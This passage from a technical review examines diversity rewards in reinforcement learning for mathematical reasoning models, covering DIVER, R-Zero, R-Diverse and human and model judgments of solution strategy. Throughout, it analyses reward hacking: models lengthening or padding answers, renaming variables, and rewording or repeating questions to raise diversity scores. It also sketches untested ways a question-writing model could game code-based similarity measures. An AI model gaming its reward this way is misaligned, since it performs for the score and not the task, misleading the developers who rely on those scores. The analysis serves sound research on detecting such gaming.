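A correctness gate stops a model from earning a diversity reward with wrong answers, though it would not have helped DQO. The clearest test is in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, which Zican Hu, Shilin Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. Their method, DIVER, rewards a solution to a mathematics problem when its wording or equations differ from those of the other responses in its group. When they gave this reward to every response, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell. Limiting it to correct responses made accuracy higher than with ordinary training. They also present a proof that the reward cannot change which behaviour is best, but it omits a required condition that DIVER does not meet.

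### The two scores

*Textual diversity* compares wording. For each response, the program calculates the BLEU overlap with every other response in the group, subtracts each result from 1 and takes the average:

TD(i) = average of 1 − BLEU(i, j) over all other responses j

To get BLEU(i, j), the program finds the share of response i's single tokens that also occur in response j, then does the same for pairs and longer n-grams. It takes the geometric mean of these shares and reduces the result if response i is shorter than response j.

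For example, the responses "add 3 to both sides" and "add 3 to each side" share three of their five words and two of their four pairs of adjacent words. If we ignore longer n-grams, their BLEU is √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55, so they count as 45% different even though they describe the same step. A third response, "guess x and check it", shares no words with the first, so it counts as 100% different. The first response therefore has a textual diversity of (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.73.

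Response length also affects this score. If a response copies another in full and then adds an equal amount of new text, about half of its n-grams match, so it counts as roughly 50% different. A response that copies only the first half of another counts as 63% different, because the brevity penalty cuts BLEU from 1 to 0.37.

*Equational diversity* is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group:

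ED(i) = formulas found only in response i / all different formulas in response i

A response without formulas scores 0. The table shows four invented responses to the problem "Twice a number plus 6 is 10. Find the number."

| Response | Formulas | ED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 6 = 10, 2x = 4, x = 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2x + 6 = 10, x + 3 = 5, x = 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2x + 6 = 10, 2x = 10 − 6, 2x = 4, x = 2 | 0.25 |
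| 4 | 2y + 6 = 10, 2y = 4, y = 2 | 1 |

Response 2 uses a slightly different method, dividing by 2 before subtracting. Response 3 uses the same method as response 1 but writes out one more step, and it scores almost as high. Response 4 is response 1 with a different letter, and it gets the maximum score.

Yang and Hansen's program at least sorted the terms of sums and products before comparing expressions, but Hu and colleagues describe no such step. Their program finds text between LaTeX's math markers and removes exact duplicates, so as described it would count "x=2" and "x = 2" as two formulas. When they compared its counts with human counts for five responses, it had found 87 of 95 equations. This comparison tests whether the program finds formulas, but not whether different strings express different ideas.

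Both scores carry some information when the model isn't rewarded for them. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues sampled twice as many responses as they needed, then trained one model on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The reward depended only on correctness. The model trained on varied responses scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. During training, it also had fewer problems for which every response was wrong. These results are a good reason to use varied training data, but they are weak evidence about what happens once a model can earn a reward by raising the score.

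### Which responses receive the reward

Hu and colleagues then added the diversity reward, with a weight λ of 0.1, to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer, and compared four rules for assigning the diversity reward.

| Responses that receive the diversity reward | Length | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | About 1,500 tokens | The best of the four, about 43% |
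| All | Grew explosively | Fell severely |
| Wrong ones only | Grew explosively | Fell severely |
| All, with a length penalty | Growth contained | Poor |

They attribute the growth in response length to reward hacking, because a longer response has more room for wording and formulas that no other response contains. A solution with ten formulas, all of which appear elsewhere in its group, scores 0 for equations. Adding thirty formulas that no other solution in the group contains raises its score to 0.75, even if they are irrelevant to the problem.

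When all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the weight of 0.1 cancels out, as it would have under the direct reward for distinct states, and training reinforces whichever wrong answers look most unusual. This would explain the collapse even though a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, far less than the 1 for a correct one. The explanation comes from the formulas, and Hu and colleagues do not test it, but it also accounts for the success of the gate, because a group of eight wrong answers has no effect when the gate is in place.

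It also suggests why the length penalty was not enough. The penalty discourages raising the score with longer answers, but a wrong answer can still raise its score by changing its notation or phrasing at the same length. Hu and colleagues' conference slides list a length explosion for this version too, which contradicts the paper. The slides use the same sentence for all three failed versions, so the paper's more specific account is probably right.

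The comparison is good evidence for the gate, since the accuracy curves differ greatly and the failure occurs with and without the extra length. It is weaker evidence about what the model learned to write. The published case studies compare DIVER with other training methods, not with the three failed versions, so they do not show whether the long responses contained irrelevant equations, repeated attempts or something closer to noise.

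### The proof that the reward is harmless

Hu and colleagues claim that the diversity reward does not change which behaviours are best, for any constant weight λ. They derive this from a well-known result on *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide a program while it learns.

Careless reward shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a study in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

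Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as how close the cyclist is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the cyclist loses as much by riding away as it gains by riding back, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such rewards preserves the best behaviour. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

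DIVER uses the diversity d of the text written so far as the potential. Each new token then earns the change in diversity, and over a response of T tokens the intermediate terms cancel:

total shaping reward = γᵀ × d(complete response) − d(prompt)

Hu and colleagues set the diversity of the prompt to 0, which leaves only the diversity of the finished response. They present this as an advantage because the program never has to score an unfinished text.

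But the remaining term can change which behaviour is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the same sum for tasks that end. The potential of the starting state does no harm, since it is the same whatever the program does, but the potential of the final state depends on the program's choices and can therefore favour one ending over another.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, entering the first gives a total of 1,000 and entering the second gives 110, so shaping gives the worse ending the higher total. To prevent this, Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the standard condition, and *Automating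 Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states it as a requirement for any task of finite length. Klassen's slides also include it for the case γ = 1.

The proof for DIVER goes wrong at the last token. It subtracts λd from the *value* of each state, meaning the reward still to come, and shows that the equations defining the best behaviour still hold. After the last token no reward is still to come, so the value must be 0, but the proof makes it −λd. This would not matter in a process that never ends. With γ below 1, the program would stay in its final state and lose (1 − γ)d at each further step, and these losses would add up to exactly what it had gained, but they never occur because a response ends.

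A small example shows the failure, though it comes from analyzing the published formulas, not from an experiment. Let γ = 1 and λ = 2, and compare two responses to one problem.

| Response | Reward for correctness | Diversity d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

The wrong response receives the higher reward, although the theorem is stated for every constant λ. At DIVER's own weight of 0.1, the totals would be 1.02 for the correct response and 0.09 for the wrong one, so correct answers still score higher. The theorem still fails in a milder way, because two correct answers that used to be equally good now receive different rewards if one is more varied.

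That difference is the purpose of a diversity reward, so adding the missing condition can't repair the proof. If the potential of the finished response were zero, the total shaping reward would be zero for every response, and DIVER would be the same as ordinary GRPO. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a similar case in a navigation task, where an agent that walks into lava and one that reaches the goal collect the same discounted total of shaping rewards. Shaping of this kind can still help an algorithm that learns from each step, because the rewards arrive at different times, but GRPO as DIVER uses it compares only the totals.

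The gate provides some protection that the theorem does not, because every correct response earns at least 1 and every wrong one earns 0, whatever their diversity. If a model can always answer correctly, it still earns the most by doing so, although varied correct answers now earn more than similar ones.

Because real models make mistakes, the gate still lets them trade a little correctness for diversity. DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65, so a correct answer earns at most 1.065. A model that is right 95% of the time and gets the full bonus on every correct answer averages 1.012, slightly more than a model that is always right and gets no bonus. Hu and colleagues' claim that the gate prevents a model from trading correctness for diversity is true of any two individual responses but not quite true of averages. A larger weight on the diversity score would let a model give up more correctness.

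### The cap and the gradual reduction

The cap limits how much reward a model can gain by raising its diversity score. Two correct solutions with diversities of 0.7 and 0.95 earn the same bonus, so training does not favor the more extreme one. If all the correct responses in a group are above the cap, they all receive the same diversity reward.

Responses may often reach the cap on the wording bonus. Hu and colleagues measured the textual diversity of a model trained with the clip-higher variant of GRPO and no diversity reward, and the average was 0.805, well above the cap. If training responses are similarly diverse, most would already earn the full bonus. Hu and colleagues do not report a run without the cap, so we can't tell how much of DIVER's stability comes from the cap and how much from the gate. They also don't say whether the cap was active in the runs where response length exploded.

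They also reduce λ gradually, so that the model explores early in training and focuses on accuracy later. This idea has some theoretical support. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, an algorithm that shrinks its shaping rewards to guarantee the original best behaviour by the end of training. The guarantee would require the extra reward to disappear, but Hu and colleagues list a λ of 0.1 and no schedule for reducing it.

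Comparing responses within each group also weakens the effect of any reduction. Suppose half the correct responses in a group have a diversity of 0.2 and the other half are at the cap of 0.65. The next table gives their advantages.

| Group | Advantage at diversity 0.2 | Advantage at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, four wrong, λ = 0.1 | +0.96 | +1.04 |
| Eight correct, λ = 0.1 | −1 | +1 |
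| Eight correct, λ = 0.001 | −1 | +1 |

Diversity makes little difference in the mixed group, but when all eight answers are correct, the weight λ again cancels out. The diversity reward therefore acts mainly on problems that the model already solves reliably, and reducing λ does not change this until λ is almost zero. This may be one reason why Hu and colleagues found similar test scores across a range of weights, which they interpret as robustness.

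### Results on tests

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Two methods in the table below are also designed to keep the model exploring. Entropy-RL restrains updates to tokens that make the model too certain, and Pass@k training rewards success across several attempts. The accuracy columns give average percentages for six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge.

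| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects | Textual diversity | Equational diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clip-higher | 40.7 | 55.2 | 0.805 | 0.575 |
| Entropy-RL | 41.8 | 56.0 | 0.549 | 0.294 |
| Pass@k training | 41.5 | 55.3 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| DIVER, wording only | 42.3 | 58.4 | – | – |
| DIVER, equations only | 43.0 | 56.5 | – | – |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 | 0.702 | 0.477 |

DIVER with both scores did better than GRPO with clip-higher by 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.6 in other subjects, and took about 5% longer to train. Four other starting models, including a Llama model and one that writes much longer responses, each gained roughly 1.5 points in mathematics. Because all five models improved, the evidence for a modest benefit is fairly convincing.

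DIVER also did well with many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, it solved 86.7% of the problems, compared with 80.0% for the original model and 76.7% for GRPO with clip-higher. Its lead over the original model was two problems out of 30.

Some of the other figures for repeated attempts are less reliable. For GRPO with clip-higher, the score on Minerva falls from 59.3% with 16 attempts to 54.9% with 32. Extra attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success, so the drop must come from sampling variation or an error. On the tests outside mathematics, the rows for the original model and for GRPO are identical at every number of attempts, which looks like a copying mistake.

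GRPO with clip-higher was less accurate than DIVER, even though it scored higher on both of DIVER's diversity measures without being rewarded for either. Hu and colleagues observe that the clip-higher model's token choices became too random late in training. A high diversity score therefore doesn't indicate useful variety by itself, and DIVER's advantage may come from encouraging variety only among correct solutions.

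Hu and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect meaning by comparing them with two measures based on embeddings. All four measures ranked the four methods in the same order. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only four methods, and the DQO experiments had already shown that irrelevant text can increase the distance between embeddings.

### What a correct answer can still hide

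The gate checks only the final answer, so it rewards any difference between two correct solutions. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct and use the same formulas, except that one calls the unknown y instead of x. Training then makes that response more likely and the other seven less likely. Models often choose different letters in ordinary use, so this trick is far more likely to appear during training than a string of random characters.

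A model can also raise its score by padding. A solution with ten shared formulas reaches the cap if the model adds nineteen irrelevant ones, which it can do after a correct answer, as the DQO model did with exam questions. Scoring only the beginning of each response might prevent this. Hu and colleagues tried that for a different reason, scoring the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, and accuracy was lower than when they scored the whole response.

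Some evidence suggests that the gated model did not pad its responses much. They stayed at about 1,500 tokens. Hu and colleagues also had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rank responses from five models for completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, with ties allowed. It ranked DIVER's responses first for 76.4% of prompts, and a judge that considers relevance and efficiency should rank responses lower if they contain long irrelevant additions.

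The judge rated how good each response was, not how much responses to the same problem differed in method. Hu and colleagues take the ranking as confirmation that their scores capture more than surface variation, but a model could get the same ranking by writing one excellent solution in eight different notations.

One of their own examples shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. The problem asks for the smallest k that allows at least 2,009 lists of k real numbers in which the product of the whole list equals the square of each number. Two DIVER responses reduce the problem to lists of 1s and −1s with an even number of −1s, count 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them, and correctly answer 12. To get the count, one uses the fact that flipping a single sign turns an even number of −1s into an odd one, so half of all lists qualify. The other adds up binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose where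 the −1s go.

Hu and colleagues present these as diverse reasoning paths, but a mathematician might call them two proofs of one step within a single approach. Equational diversity can't show which description is right, because it would reward using the formulas for the binomial coefficients in the same way as changing a variable's letter. To find out whether DIVER broadens a model's range of methods, researchers would need to count strategies, as Lee and colleagues did.

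## Self-play models that write their own questions

DIVER gave a solution the full diversity reward for calling the unknown y instead of x. A model that writes mathematics problems can similarly change a question's story and numbers but keep the method of solution. This matters in *self-play*, where one model practises only on the problems another writes. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Diverse* that in a self-play system called R-Zero, the penalty for repetitive questions fell from round to round while the questions became more repetitive.

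### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, the Challenger and the Solver, and train both with GRPO. Each round has three stages:

1. The Challenger trains for five steps on writing problems. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the Challenger's reward depends on how far those answers agree.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the most common one.
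3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on these problems. It earns 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.

Nobody supplies problems or solutions, so a "right" answer is simply the one the Solver gives most often. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

difficulty reward = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

This value is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven do, and 0 when all ten do. It is based on the theory that the Solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time.

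With this reward alone, a Challenger that had found one suitable problem could write it over and over. R-Zero therefore subtracts a penalty for repetition. The program calculates the BLEU overlap between every two questions in a batch and sorts them into clusters, using an overlap of 0.5 as the threshold. A question in cluster C, in a batch of B questions, then loses

repetition penalty = |C| / B

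where |C| is the number of questions in the cluster. In a batch of 100, a question unlike any other loses 0.01, and each of 40 near-copies loses 0.40. The total reward can't fall below zero. Huang and colleagues chose BLEU because it is fast to compute.

Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests fell from 49.07 to 45.76. But the formula gives the Challenger little reason to produce more than modest variety. If it writes a single problem in ten wordings that BLEU counts as different, each question loses only 0.10. Writing a hundred different problems instead would reduce that loss by only 0.09, to 0.01.

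### The same problem in a different story

R-Zero improves its models for a few rounds and then makes them worse. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.06, 48.44 and 49.07 after the first three rounds, and 46.52 after the fourth. Huang and colleagues concluded that wrong answers could not be the whole cause of the decline, and suggested a loss of diversity as another. The share of majority answers that were correct did fall from 71% to 42% over those rounds, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline while 71% were still correct, and the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were.

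Li and colleagues tested for that loss by measuring how similar the questions were in the mathematics they required, both within a round and across rounds. Both kinds of repetition rose while R-Zero's own penalty fell. They call this the *diversity illusion* and attribute it to two gaps in the penalty. The penalty compares only the wording of questions, and it compares each question only with others in the same batch, so the Challenger can return to an old problem in a later round without being penalized.

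Their illustration of the second gap is a pair of problems about chickens and rabbits and about cars and wheels. Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and a car park has cars and motorcycles, 20 vehicles in all, with 56 wheels. The questions "How many rabbits?" and "How many cars?" share few words with each other, but both come down to

x + y = n₁
2x + 4y = n₂

and a Solver that can do one can do the other.

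Unlike the random characters in Wang and colleagues' experiment, each question makes sense and would be a reasonable exercise the first time it appeared. The fault is in the collection, so nobody could find it by reading one question.

Rewording a problem to escape the BLEU penalty counts as reward hacking, but repeating problems from earlier rounds may not, because the penalty never covered them. Li and colleagues don't show how repetition develops in a run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty led the Challenger to reword its problems or merely failed to stop it from settling on a few.

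The examples Li and colleagues print are better evidence that the method lacks memory of earlier rounds than that BLEU is weak. Three questions from different rounds ask, with slightly different openings, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. Li and colleagues say that such questions might pass a BLEU filter. With R-Zero's settings, however, the three pairs overlap by 0.63, 0.57 and 0.48, and the clustering would group all three questions together if they appeared in one batch. The questions in a second set of three differ only in their numbers and overlap by about 0.7. Only one printed set, a pair of word problems about painting rows of houses so that neighbours never match, differs enough in wording to avoid being grouped together.

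*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that R-Zero's questions narrow. The researchers ran a slightly modified R-Zero three times at each of two model sizes. They tracked the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the number of distinct question types, and a measure of how much a learner could extract from the questions. Both had settled by the second round. A score for overlapping wording stayed flat throughout, so it did not reveal the narrowing.

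A novelty measure based on embeddings also failed to detect the loss of variety, so replacing words with embeddings doesn't guarantee detection. The questions also became much easier. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the Solver's average success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in a single round, so lost variety may not be the only reason the questions stopped being useful.

### Adding a memory and comparing solutions

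R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's training loop but changes how it compares questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B first translates each question into a short Python function that solves it. It is instructed to leave out comments and descriptive names such as "apple" or "speed", and to put all the numbers in the function's first line. The questions about chickens and cars should then produce nearly the same code. Another model turns the code into an embedding, and R-Diverse compares these embeddings instead of using BLEU.

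The program also stores the embeddings of usable questions from every earlier round. If M is a new question's highest similarity to anything in this memory, and A is its average similarity to everything in it, the question loses

memory penalty = ½ max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ max(0, A − 0.25)

The part with M discourages copies of a particular question, while the part with A discourages questions from a crowded area of the memory, even if they aren't very close to any stored question.

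For example, an exact copy of an old question has M = 1. If its average similarity is 0.45, it loses 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Li and colleagues' difficulty reward uses half of R-Zero's scale, with a maximum of 0.5, so a copy of ideal difficulty could still earn up to 0.15. It would still earn less than a new question of the same difficulty, and GRPO trains on that comparison.

Some repetition is deliberate. Old questions from the memory make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that the Solver doesn't forget earlier skills as the new questions change.

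The table gives average scores on the seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 56.46 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse leads R-Zero by 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger one. The gap is much wider after five rounds, mostly because the smaller model lost almost all its gains under R-Zero.

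The lead at three rounds is not reliable to two decimal places. The conference version of R-Zero lists 49.93 and 53.72 in its main table, which would make the leads 0.75 and 1.68. The whole discrepancy comes from two 30-problem exams, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, since the other five test scores match exactly.

Scores on AIME 2025 are especially erratic. The smaller R-Diverse model scored 2.19 on it after two rounds and 16.04 after four, enough to raise the seven-test average by two points. Without AIME 2025, the average falls from 58.1 to 57.6 between the third and fourth rounds before reaching 59.5 in the fifth, so the rise in every round that Li and colleagues emphasise depends on that test. R-Diverse still leads R-Zero when AIME 2025 is excluded, by 58.1 to 56.5 after three rounds.

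### What each part adds

Li and colleagues removed the parts of R-Diverse in turn, using the 4-billion model.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.59 |
| No old questions in the Solver's training | 51.18 |
| No penalty for highest similarity (M) | 50.60 |
| No penalty for average similarity (A) | 50.64 |
| Neither similarity penalty | 49.88 |
| No memory at all | 49.62 |
| No translation into code | 50.79 |
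| No embeddings | 51.05 |
| Neither code nor embeddings | 50.50 |

Removing the memory lowers the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison by solver code lowers it by 2.1. Both reduced versions still score far above the 42.9 that R-Zero reached after five rounds, so either improvement alone appears to prevent most of the collapse. The memory therefore works reasonably well even with a cruder way of comparing questions.

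The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Dropping the code translation alone lowers performance by 1.8 points, almost as much as dropping both the code and the embeddings, so the effects of the two steps are not additive. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so a one-point difference could come from a few AIME problems.

The ablations also don't show why performance improved. More varied questions are a plausible cause, but Li and colleagues don't compare how often the majority answers were correct in the two systems. If R-Diverse's questions led to fewer wrong training answers, that would also help the Solver.

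### The measure and the training target

Most of the evidence that R-Diverse's questions are more varied comes from the score it was trained to improve. The measure of repetition across rounds is the mean of the highest and the average similarity to the memory, using the same code embeddings, so it is the memory penalty without the thresholds. The measures of repetition within a round and of how widely the questions spread also use these embeddings. Less repetition by such measures shows that training worked as designed, but not that the questions require more skills.

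The same measures are better evidence against R-Zero, because its Challenger was never trained on them. But some of their rise across rounds may come from the growing memory, since a larger memory is more likely to contain a close match.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether new questions duplicated old ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. But GPT-4o compared each new question only with the three old questions that the similarity search had picked out. If a repeated problem produced unusual code, the search could miss the original, and GPT-4o could not compare the two.

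The 53% also reflects a broad definition of duplicates. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if both use the same core method, such as modular arithmetic, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. By that standard, many of the problems in a good textbook chapter would be duplicates. The comparison between the systems is more informative than either percentage, though it still depends on the search.

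A Challenger could probably game the new measure too. It could attach an irrelevant condition to a familiar problem. For example, asking for the number of rabbits and then for the remainder when that number is divided by 7 adds a line of code but hardly any difficulty. It could also phrase a problem so that the translating model writes a search through every possibility instead of a pair of equations, even though the Solver might still use the same method. Nobody has reported either trick, but five rounds with five Challenger steps each give a model little time to find one.

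Muddled questions are a more immediate concern because both parts of the reward can favour them. If a question has no answer, the Solver's attempts may disagree, which makes the question look difficult. The translating model has instructions to guess the most likely meaning of a flawed question, and the resulting code may look new.

Two of the questions that Li and colleagues print as examples of growing sophistication are impossible. One defines a number n as "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n), a whole number calculated from n, by each divisor of n always leaves a prime remainder. No such number exists, because 1 is a divisor of every number and dividing by 1 leaves 0, which isn't prime. The other asks for arrangements of "MATHEMATICS" in which the vowels stand together in alphabetical order and no identical letters touch, but alphabetical order puts the two As side by side. The examples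 are labeled with the name of the R-Zero framework, so they may not come from a Challenger trained with the new penalties.

There is also some evidence that most questions had definite answers. Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The Solver from the previous round agreed with GPT-4o on 47% to 51% of them, which would be unlikely if most had no definite answer.

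### Other ways to keep the questions varied

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, counts how many questions fall in each region of an embedding space instead of comparing questions one by one. The program divides a set of existing mathematics problems into 128 clusters and assigns each new question to the nearest one. Questions in rarely visited clusters get a larger bonus, and the counts carry over between rounds. The bonus multiplies the reward for difficulty, so a question that is far too easy or too hard gets no reward, even if its cluster is rarely visited. The method beat R-Zero by about 4 points on both AMC and Minerva.

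With only 128 clusters, the Challenger can't keep finding new ones the way it could keep generating new strings of random digits. But with one template for each cluster, it could cover all 128 evenly and get a perfect coverage count while repeating the same templates forever.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger human-written problems as examples. Mishra objects that this biases the questions towards the topics people chose, though his own clusters also come from a human-written collection.

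Dineen and colleagues encourage variety without scoring it. For each batch, they block the Challenger from using a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary, except for a few tokens needed for formatting. The Challenger soon becomes unable to repeat a template it has been reusing word for word. It could still substitute synonyms, but it has no diversity score to raise by doing so. On measures not used in training, its questions were more varied in both meaning and wording, and this held when the researchers counted only questions that another model judged well posed.

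With the 8-billion-parameter model, hiding 25% of the vocabulary raised the Solver's average on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the same setting lowered it from 38.3 to 36.5, while hiding 15% raised it to 39.3. The smaller model seems to have had trouble writing good questions when so many words were hidden.

R-Zero's original penalty is still used despite these findings. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later self-play method, groups questions by BLEU and penalizes each question according to the relative size of its cluster.

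## Counting solution strategies in mathematics

R-Diverse compared questions by the code that solves them, which reflects the mathematics more closely than their wording does. Lee and colleagues compared solutions to a single problem more directly, by strategy. They asked people whether two solutions used the same strategy, checked a language model's judgments against those answers, and used the model to count strategies before and after training. Models trained with DQO or DIVER used fewer strategies after training than before. When the researchers rewarded a model for using strategies that one judge counted as different, a second judge counted even fewer strategies than after ordinary GRPO.

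### What counts as a different strategy

*Approach-level diversity* is variation in the strategies that correctly solve the same problem. By Lee and colleagues' definition, two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of the following:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
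- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry

Differences in wording, notation or layout count only as surface diversity.

In one example, the problem is to find the length of the line that bisects the angle at C in a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Six correct responses from one model all begin by finding that the line divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a ready-made formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. A strict reader might still count all six as a single strategy.

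To test how well people agree on such cases, the researchers collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, half of which they considered to share an approach. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged the pairs, with two working independently on each. Each pair's two annotators agreed 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the definition is much easier to apply in algebra than in those subjects. The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

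### Why rewording misleads the usual scores

The researchers tested two of the usual diversity scores, the distance between embeddings and a *bigram distance*, which is 1 minus the share of word pairs that two solutions have in common. The scores often disagreed with these human labels, and the researchers found two causes.

One difficulty is that most solutions share some text whatever their strategy, such as a restatement of the problem or the first step in the triangle example. For a typical problem, about 61% of the words in a correct solution also appeared in the other correct solutions, by a measure that weights each word by how many solutions contain it. On problems with more shared text than this, both scores were much worse at distinguishing strategies.

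The other cause is rewording. Here are three openings for a problem about adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10:

- A: "we want the sum from 1 to 10 so pair 1 with 10"
- B: "we want the sum from 1 to 10 so add each number in turn"
- C: "matching 10 and 1 gives five pairs of 11"

A and C use the same method but have no adjacent word pairs in common, so their bigram distance is 1. A and B use different methods but share 8 of their 17 distinct word pairs, so their distance is 0.53.

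Lee and colleagues tested this by rewriting real solutions without changing the approach. The lighter rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0. Even after these rewrites, pairs with the same strategy were further apart than the original pairs with different strategies. Heavier rewrites, which also changed the overall presentation, increased the distance only a little more.

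The test compares rewritten pairs with different-strategy pairs that were not rewritten, and rewriting the latter would presumably have increased their distances too. The result still matters for training because a model rewarded for distance can increase its reward by rewording a solution, which is easier than finding a new one.

### Using a language model as the judge

Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 to sort correct solutions into clusters by approach. In early trials, it put solutions in different clusters too readily, for example because one included an extra check. In the final instructions, the researchers listed surface differences to ignore and told the model to merge clusters when the distinction was unclear.

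*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also tells its judge to ignore wording and variable names, and to declare a tie if the difference between two sets of answers is mostly superficial. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), GPT-5.4 rates a set of solutions from 0 to 10 for differences in reasoning flow, formulas and overall approach, and the final score is the average of the three. Reordering the steps of one method could raise the rating for reasoning flow, and so the final score.

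GPT-5.2 matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It was wrong on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed. These figures imply that it matched the researchers' ruling on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, no better than guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall, with more errors on the clear pairs and fewer on the disputed ones. Both judges are therefore good at recognising plain differences in strategy but unreliable on pairs that people dispute.

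The human labels also cover only pairs of solutions, whereas counting strategies requires sorting up to 64 solutions to one problem into clusters. GPT-5.2 does this in batches of up to eight, then merges clusters across batches by comparing one representative from each. Lee and colleagues do not report having humans check the complete clusterings.

Many problems have only one sensible method, so the researchers selected problems that allow several. GPT-5.2 wrote four plans for each problem, a smaller model tried to carry them out, and the problem stayed in the set if at least three distinct plans led to a correct answer. A third of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, passed, compared with 9 of 1,319 in GSM8K. The figure for GSM8K is low partly because the filter also removes problems with very short solutions, but it still suggests that little of the variety DQO added there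 could have come from new strategies.

### What the common scores can detect

Lee and colleagues tested five scores on sets of four solutions to the same problem, using the judge's clusters as the reference. They measured how often each score ranked the set with more approaches higher. The five scores were bigram distance, BLEU overlap, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a score that compares a language model's summaries of each solution's steps.

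All five scores distinguished sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two reasonably well, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. The pattern held for solutions from three models and on problems from OlympiadBench, a harder set. On individual pairs of solutions, embedding distance was the weakest score, and the elaborate step-by-step score did no better than counting word pairs.

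The difference to detect is also smaller in the harder comparisons, as the table shows. Four solutions form six pairs, and most of the scores are averages over those pairs.

| Comparison | How the four solutions divide | Pairs with the same approach |
|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4, or 2 + 2 | 6, or 2 |
| Two approaches or three | 2 + 2, or 2 + 1 + 1 | 2, or 1 |
| Three approaches or four | 2 + 1 + 1, or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1, or 0 |

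Going from one approach to two changes four pairs, but each additional approach after that changes only one. A score with the same accuracy on every pair would therefore do worse in the last two rows. The common scores contain weak information about strategy, which differences in wording easily obscure. A developer might still use them to detect that a model has come to rely on a single method.

### Strategies after training with DQO and DIVER

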